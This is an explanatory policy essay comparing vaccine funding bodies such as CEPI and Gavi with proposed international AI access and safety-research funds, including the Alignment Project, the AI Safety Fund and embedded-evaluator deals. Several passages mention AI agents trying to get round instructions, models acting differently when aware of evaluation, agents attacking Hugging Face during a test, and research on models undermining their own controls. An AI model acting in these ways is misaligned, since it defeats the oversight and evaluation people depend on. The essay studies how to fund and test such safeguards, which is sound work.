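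A fund might have other sources of influence. Dennis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's charter begins with "broadly distributed benefits" and that Google DeepMind has a similar mission. Public pressure helped secure AstraZeneca's no-profit vaccine price, so it might also secure discounts on AI. Rivalry between states could help too. Dennis and colleagues report that Trump administration officials want to spread American AI in emerging markets to counter adversaries' influence. Countries that negotiated together could exploit that competition better than each could alone, though they would be bargaining with governments as much as with companies.

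Cost is a separate problem, because a course of vaccination ends, while people keep using AI and someone has to pay each time. Spread over 100 million users and five years, CEPI's $3.6 billion would come to $7.20 per person per year, or 60 cents a month. Gavi has a milder form of this problem, since there are new children to vaccinate every year, and it shares the cost with countries through co-financing. An AI fund could do the same. The price of a given level of performance also tends to fall. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard dropped about tenfold every two years. A fund that offered last year's capabilities could therefore serve more people each year, but one that promised the latest models could not count on falling costs.

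The need for a fund is also less obvious than it was for epidemic vaccines, which had few buyers before an outbreak. More than a billion people already use AI, and Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that the main commercial assistants were available in most countries. A general subsidy would partly pay for access that people already have, sometimes for free.

Offering access as a reward also works less well when advanced AI is widely sold. A government has little reason to accept limits on its military in exchange for something its citizens can already buy. It might accept such limits in exchange for a model that isn't for sale, but developers withhold models mainly when they consider them dangerous.

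### Two doubts about spreading powerful models

Ho and colleagues saw in 2023 that the Collaborative's work would also spread the dangerous uses of advanced AI if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and easy to copy. To achieve either of its purposes, the Collaborative would have to give many people the technology's benefits or put it under the control of a broad coalition. Outsiders can imitate a widely available model by studying its answers, and every additional site that holds a model's parameters gives thieves another chance to steal them. Even defensive uses carry this risk, because a system able to protect a power grid would probably come from a highly capable general model that someone could misuse to attack one.

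The proposed remedies are tight security, a clear mandate and selective membership. The Collaborative could exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or require members to join a governance regime first. Either restriction would make the body safer but less universal. CEPI never faced this choice with its vaccines, because a vaccinated person in one country poses no threat to another.

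The risk of misuse depends heavily on what the fund distributes. If it paid for more people to use a commercial assistant through the developer's own servers, the developer could still monitor use and cut off abusers, and the new users would add little to the very large number of existing ones. The risk is much greater for models that developers have judged too dangerous to sell.

The second doubt is that access achieves little by itself. People also need electricity, an internet connection, relevant skills and local firms that can turn a model into a useful product. Velasco and colleagues cite 2023 figures of 27% internet connectivity in the least developed countries and 63% worldwide. Africa has 17% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and many poorer countries would need to build new power stations before they could run new data centres. According to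 the UN's financing report, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

Ho and colleagues conclude that overcoming these obstacles would be expensive, and that a Collaborative might do less for poor people than other development spending. Velasco and colleagues add that a country that waits may be able to adopt AI later at a lower price. Vaccines also need supporting infrastructure, such as refrigerators and nurses, and Gavi helps pay for health systems as well as doses. But Gavi can build on existing clinics and vaccination programmes. In many places an AI fund would have less to build on, and the money it spent on cables and training would not be available for models.

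### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. This was close to the defensive use that Ho and colleagues had imagined, except that a company, not an international body, chose the recipients.

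The chosen organisations had only a short head start, because on 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. How much the organisations gained is also unclear. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

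Even so, the case resembles early vaccine supply because a protective technology was scarce and the supplier decided who got it first. Outsiders received some of the benefit, since a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs the update. Organisations that depend on software no one in the programme was checking gained much less.

A fund is unlikely to have enough money to buy access to a programme like this, but it might negotiate access in advance. Before the next such model exists, governments and labs could agree to reserve a set number of places for hospitals, banks and cyber-defence teams in poorer countries. The developer would still have to trust each organisation to keep the model secure, so the fund might help most by vetting candidates and paying for their security. This would cost far less than subsidising AI for whole populations.

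### Open-weight models and neglected languages

A fund could avoid most of the bargaining problem by using open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A three-month delay hardly matters for teaching, farming advice or government paperwork.

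The fund would then buy computing power from competing hosts and would not need any lab's permission. Local developers could adapt the model, and its maker could not later withdraw it or raise the price. The misuse objection is also much weaker, since the model is already available to anyone able to run it.

Even with open-weight models, the fund would have to pay for computing power every month. It could not force developers to keep publishing their best models, and some donors might refuse to pay for a Chinese model. The gap is also wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, so open-weight models are a poorer substitute there for restricted releases like Mythos Preview.

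The case for public money is strongest where companies have little reason to invest, as with languages whose speakers are few or poor. The UN's financing report describes shortages of data in such languages and in fields such as agriculture and health. A fund could pay universities and local firms to collect recordings and texts, adapt an open-weight model and test it with the people who would use it. Such grants would be much closer to CEPI's push funding than a bulk purchase from a leading lab, and the recipients would need the money enough to accept conditions on open publication and pricing. Creating a dataset is also mostly a one-time cost, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

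Commercial models may improve in these languages without any help, which would make some of the spending redundant. The fund could limit that risk by testing current models before each grant and paying only where they still perform badly.

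## A joint fund for AI safety research

CEPI's push funding suits safety research better than it suits access, because many of the safety methods a fund would pay for don't exist yet. Even so, the best-known proposal for joint research is modeled on physics laboratories.

### One laboratory or many grants

The AI Safety Project is another of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues described in 2023. They modelled it on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an international fusion experiment in southern France. The Project would have its own researchers, engineers and computing power, and would negotiate access to AI models with the companies that build them. Its staff would work on making advanced AI more reliable and harder to misuse, and would publish their safety findings for anyone to use. Member states could jointly own any commercially valuable by-products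 or license them cheaply, which would give governments a further reason to join.

CEPI pays many outside teams and runs no laboratory of its own. CERN and ITER need a central site because physicists share a machine that few countries could afford alone. Some safety research has a similar need, since few universities could afford to train a very large model and watch how dangerous behaviour develops. A central laboratory would also need only one security system and one access agreement with each AI company, while a fund with 60 grantees might need dozens of each.

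Grants work better than a central laboratory when nobody knows which approach will succeed. If the head of a laboratory chooses the wrong research agenda, most of the staff may spend years on it. A fund can back rival ideas, as CEPI has done with its five Bundibugyo vaccines, and drop weak projects at set stages. It can also start sooner, because the research teams already exist. AI safety is a young field with many competing approaches, so grants seem the better starting point, provided the fund also supplies computing power.

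Both designs assume that safety research is a public good. If a company learns how to stop its AI agents from deceiving users, its rivals can copy the method and the public is safer, but only that company has paid for the work. Ho and colleagues think such research may be underfunded by default. But the market failure is milder than for epidemic vaccines, because an AI company can lose customers if its products misbehave. OpenAI says it already invests heavily in safety research. Pooled money would probably add most to research that isn't aimed at a product, or whose results might delay a company's release.

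### The funds that already exist

At least two pooled funds already make grants for AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs one of them, the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems act as people intend. The project launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies.

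The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely". It expects to offer other academic grants.

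The AI Safety Fund is smaller and closer to the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with philanthropic donors in October 2023. In its second round, 11 grantees, including universities, non-profits and small firms, shared more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). The Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, plans to spend the fund's remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

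| Fund | Size | Who pays | Share of CEPI's 2027–2031 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI, 2027–2031 | $3.6 billion, under two-fifths of it secured | Governments and charities | 100% |
| Alignment Project | About $36 million | Governments, companies and philanthropies | 1% |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Four AI companies and philanthropies | About 0.3% |

CEPI has committed more to Moderna's Bundibugyo vaccine (up to $50 million) than the whole Alignment Project has raised. Safety research needs no clinical trials or vaccine factories, so it can achieve more with less money. But the Alignment Project's average of about £450,000 per project would pay for only a few researchers and very little large-scale model training. Donors seem to have more money for AI safety than the pooled funds have attracted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised commitments of around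 $71 million in six months of 2026, about twice the Alignment Project's total.

The rules on ownership and publication are unclear. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, says that assessors will consider how applicants plan to share their findings, but leaves the terms of each grant to a later funding agreement. It does not say who owns the results or whether a funder can delay publication. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement gives no terms on either point. CEPI, by contrast, requires open publication.

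Companies that pay may also have a say in what the Alignment Project funds. An independent panel assesses full applications, but the guidance allows each funder to score them by its own criteria before the final decision. OpenAI has said its money will not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That is plausible for the first round, since the timetable put funding decisions in November 2025, three months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. But OpenAI now provides about a fifth of the money, and one of the fund's expert advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

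The AI Safety Fund lost the safeguard of outside administration in June 2025, when the Meridian Institute, which had administered it, announced that the institute was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then. An AI safety fund has more reason than CEPI to keep donors in a minority on its board, because its research may expose faults in a corporate donor's products.

### One grant, from call to adoption

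A university team might want to build a monitor, a second AI model that watches an AI agent and raises an alarm when the agent tries to get round its instructions. The AI Safety Fund has already paid Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to build something similar.

CEPI's first two steps would work well. The fund would issue a call that names the problem, as CEPI names a disease, and outside scientists would review the proposals. The award contract could require the team to publish its results and to license the monitor cheaply to any developer. Safety grants would most likely go to universities and small firms, the partners that accepted such terms from CEPI most readily.

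At the first stage review, the fund could check how much of the researchers' planted sabotage the monitor had caught and how many false alarms it had raised. If the monitor had missed most of the sabotage, the fund could stop paying. A good score would be harder to interpret, because the monitor might recognise the researchers' staged examples but miss what a real agent would try. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes earlier work showing that AI models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Stage reviews would therefore be more useful for dropping failed projects than for identifying successful ones.

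The Alignment Project already uses a version of staged payment. It normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones. This protects the donors, but a small non-profit may struggle to cover salaries while it waits.

The comparison with CEPI fails once the monitor is finished, because developers have no agreed test to show that it makes AI safe. In a vaccine trial, researchers can compare how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough for a licence. The worst failures a monitor should prevent may never have happened, so researchers cannot count how many it stops. A monitor that works on this year's agents may also fail on next year's.

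Even routine evaluation results are hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that the software around a model can change how well it performs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

A fund could reduce this problem by paying for shared tests before it paid for more monitors. An independent group would keep the test cases secret and test every grantee's monitor on the same agents. Donors could then compare projects fairly, though they would still have to judge whether the best monitor was good enough to rely on.

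Adoption is the other gap. Gavi can buy a licensed vaccine for poorer countries. A monitor needs no equivalent buyer, since copying software costs almost nothing and the fund could give it away. But an AI company would have to fit the monitor to its own systems, pay for the computing power to run it and tolerate false alarms that interrupt customers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside assessments may achieve little if they carry no weight in companies' decisions, which is also true of safety methods.

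The Alignment Project offers some teams venture capital to turn their research into products, but that doesn't guarantee buyers. The companies that pay into a fund are the most likely to adopt the methods it supports, which is a good reason to accept their money despite the conflict of interest. Before awarding a grant, the fund could ask these companies to commit to trying any method that passes the shared tests.

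### Access to the leading models

Ho and colleagues worried that AI companies would refuse the Project the access it needed, because an outside researcher might copy a model or work out how the company had trained it. They proposed restricting membership, tightening security and dividing information so that each researcher saw only part of it.

They also pointed out that projects need different kinds of access. Researchers can develop many safety tests by sending questions to a model over the internet. Studying a model's internal workings requires access to its parameters, though not necessarily those of the newest model. Open-weight models can meet much of this need.

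Outsiders cannot use open-weight models to see what happens inside a company before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The AI Safety Fund initially supported only research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024).

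Companies have since begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with internal tools similar to those its own risk assessors use. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove sensitive information in agreed categories and decides what falls within them.

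METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, so readers at least know that much of the supporting evidence is missing.

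OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo has six people there for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out stricter terms for a six-week project:

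- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access.
- Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it.
- OpenAI can request redactions, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.
- Transluce takes no payment and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026)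 welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

These agreements weaken the objection about access without removing it. They show that leading companies will admit some outsiders, which was uncertain in 2023. But the assessors only check the companies' work, whereas a grantee with a new training method might need to retrain a model. That is a much bigger request, and a company is unlikely to grant it to 60 separate teams.

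A central institution is better placed to test safety methods on top models. The UK AI Security Institute says it already has priority access to them. If the companies agreed, its staff could test grantees' methods on those models and report the results, so grantees would not need to handle the models.

### Drawing researchers away from the companies

Ho and colleagues also worried that the Project would hire safety researchers away from the companies building advanced AI. Those companies need people who can spot problems during development, and researchers may understand a system better when they work beside its builders. Ho and colleagues suggested that company researchers could hold joint appointments or advise the Project part-time.

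A central laboratory could draw experienced staff away from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a much larger international institution would probably take more. Its work might justify the loss, but the companies would have fewer experienced people to question their decisions from inside.

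Grants cause less of this problem because most recipients can stay where they are. They can also bring in people from other fields. The Alignment Project's first round, for example, included mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. The fund turned down more than nine in ten applications. Some were presumably weak, but a larger fund could probably support more research without hiring from the leading companies.
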